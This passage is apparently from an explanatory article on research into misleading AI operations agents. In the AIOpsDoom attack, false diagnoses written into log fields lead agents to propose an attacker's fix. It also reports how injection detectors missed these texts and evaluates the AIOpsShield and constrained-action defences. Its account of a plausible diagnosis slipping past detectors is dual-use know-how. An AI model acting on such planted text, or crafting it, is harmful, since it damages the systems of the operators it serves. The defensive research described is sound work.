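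A run counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's fix, so a careful human reviewer could have stopped some of these attacks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the difference between them suggests that current ones might do better, but an attacker can try again after a failure. The attack was least effective on a hotel booking site, where it succeeded in 82% of runs, because the only telemetry an outsider could affect there recorded web addresses, and the encoding of these addresses garbled the attacker's text.

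### Misleading evidence instead of a command

The researchers also planted ten ordinary prompt injections through the same log records, in the setup that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of the runs and ignored it in most of the others.

The agent's job is to find a cause and a fix, and AIOpsDoom's text supplies both, so the agent can follow it without abandoning its task. The text recommends an action, but the agent acts because it accepts the diagnosis, much as a technician might follow bad advice in a manual. As with the cover stories in Canale's tests, labelling the text as data wouldn't help. The agent would have to work out that the explanation is false, or at least notice that a server wouldn't write repair advice in a username field.

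Injection detectors look for signs of an attempt to redirect a model, such as an order to ignore its instructions. A sentence about an outdated server contains no such signs. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of AIOpsDoom's texts, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm, so there may be room to make them stricter, but a detector that blocked every plausible diagnosis would also block useful error messages.

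### Removing visitors' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the attacker's words before the agent sees them, whether or not they look suspicious. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends test requests containing a harmless marker to every input it can find, then searches the telemetry for the marker. Each record that contains the marker has a field an outsider can write to. A language model then writes templates that recognise such records and separate the outsider's fields from the rest. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

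When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still link fifty errors to the one user who caused them. Human staff can still read the original logs.

With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded. To measure its effect on normal work, the researchers gave an agent 12 faults, three times each, with no attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the faults were of only two kinds. A fault caused by unusual input, such as a name with a character that crashes the software, might be harder to diagnose if the agent can't see the name.

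AIOpsShield doesn't protect fields that the test requests missed, or records with no regular structure for a template to match. The company has an advantage here because it can read its own source code and add inputs that the automatic search overlooked. AIOpsShield also doesn't cover text that reaches the agent by other routes, such as a malicious tool. It removes only text, so an attacker can still influence what the agent investigates by causing real errors.

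The researchers expect their attack to work on AI systems in security operations centres too. The defence may not transfer as well, because visitors' text is little help in repairing a website but is often the evidence in a security investigation.

### A fixed list of repairs

A company can also limit the damage a misled agent can do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model can't write commands. It can only choose from six actions: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account or run a script that the company has prepared. The model also supplies the target, such as the address to block. Ordinary software checks that the target is correctly formatted, inserts it into a prewritten command and checks the finished command before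 sending it.

Under this design, AIOpsDoom could trigger a database downgrade only if the company had prepared a script for one. The restriction also rules out many legitimate repairs, such as installing an update. Koutidis and colleagues accept that these would need a longer list or human approval.

The researchers tested the system with 54 alerts from three kinds of simulated attack, and the model proposed 41 actions. Of these, 36 were correct proposals to block the address of a password-guessing attacker. One correctly proposed stopping a process but named the wrong process. The other four proposed blocking an address in response to the misuse of a valid account, when the right response was to disable the account. The system held all 41 for manual approval and ran none of them. They say that the check on targets would have rejected the wrong process, but the test didn't show what would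 happen if the system ran approved types of action automatically.

The design also includes a second layer, a language model that screens incoming text for injections. It caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, compared with 25% for the same model without the extra layer, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the hostile inputs were harmful requests taken from jailbreak test collections and placed inside log entries. These are very different from a false diagnosis, so the result gives little reason to expect the screening to stop AIOpsDoom. The screening also raised the typical response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is acceptable for a repair that someone will review but too slow for checking logins.

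An attacker can still manipulate the model's choice of action and target. For example, a false alert could lead the model to block the address of the company's payment provider. The command would pass every automatic check because blocking is on the list of allowed actions and the address has the right form. To prevent this, the company would need a separate list of addresses that the system must never block, or a person who recognises the address before approving the action.
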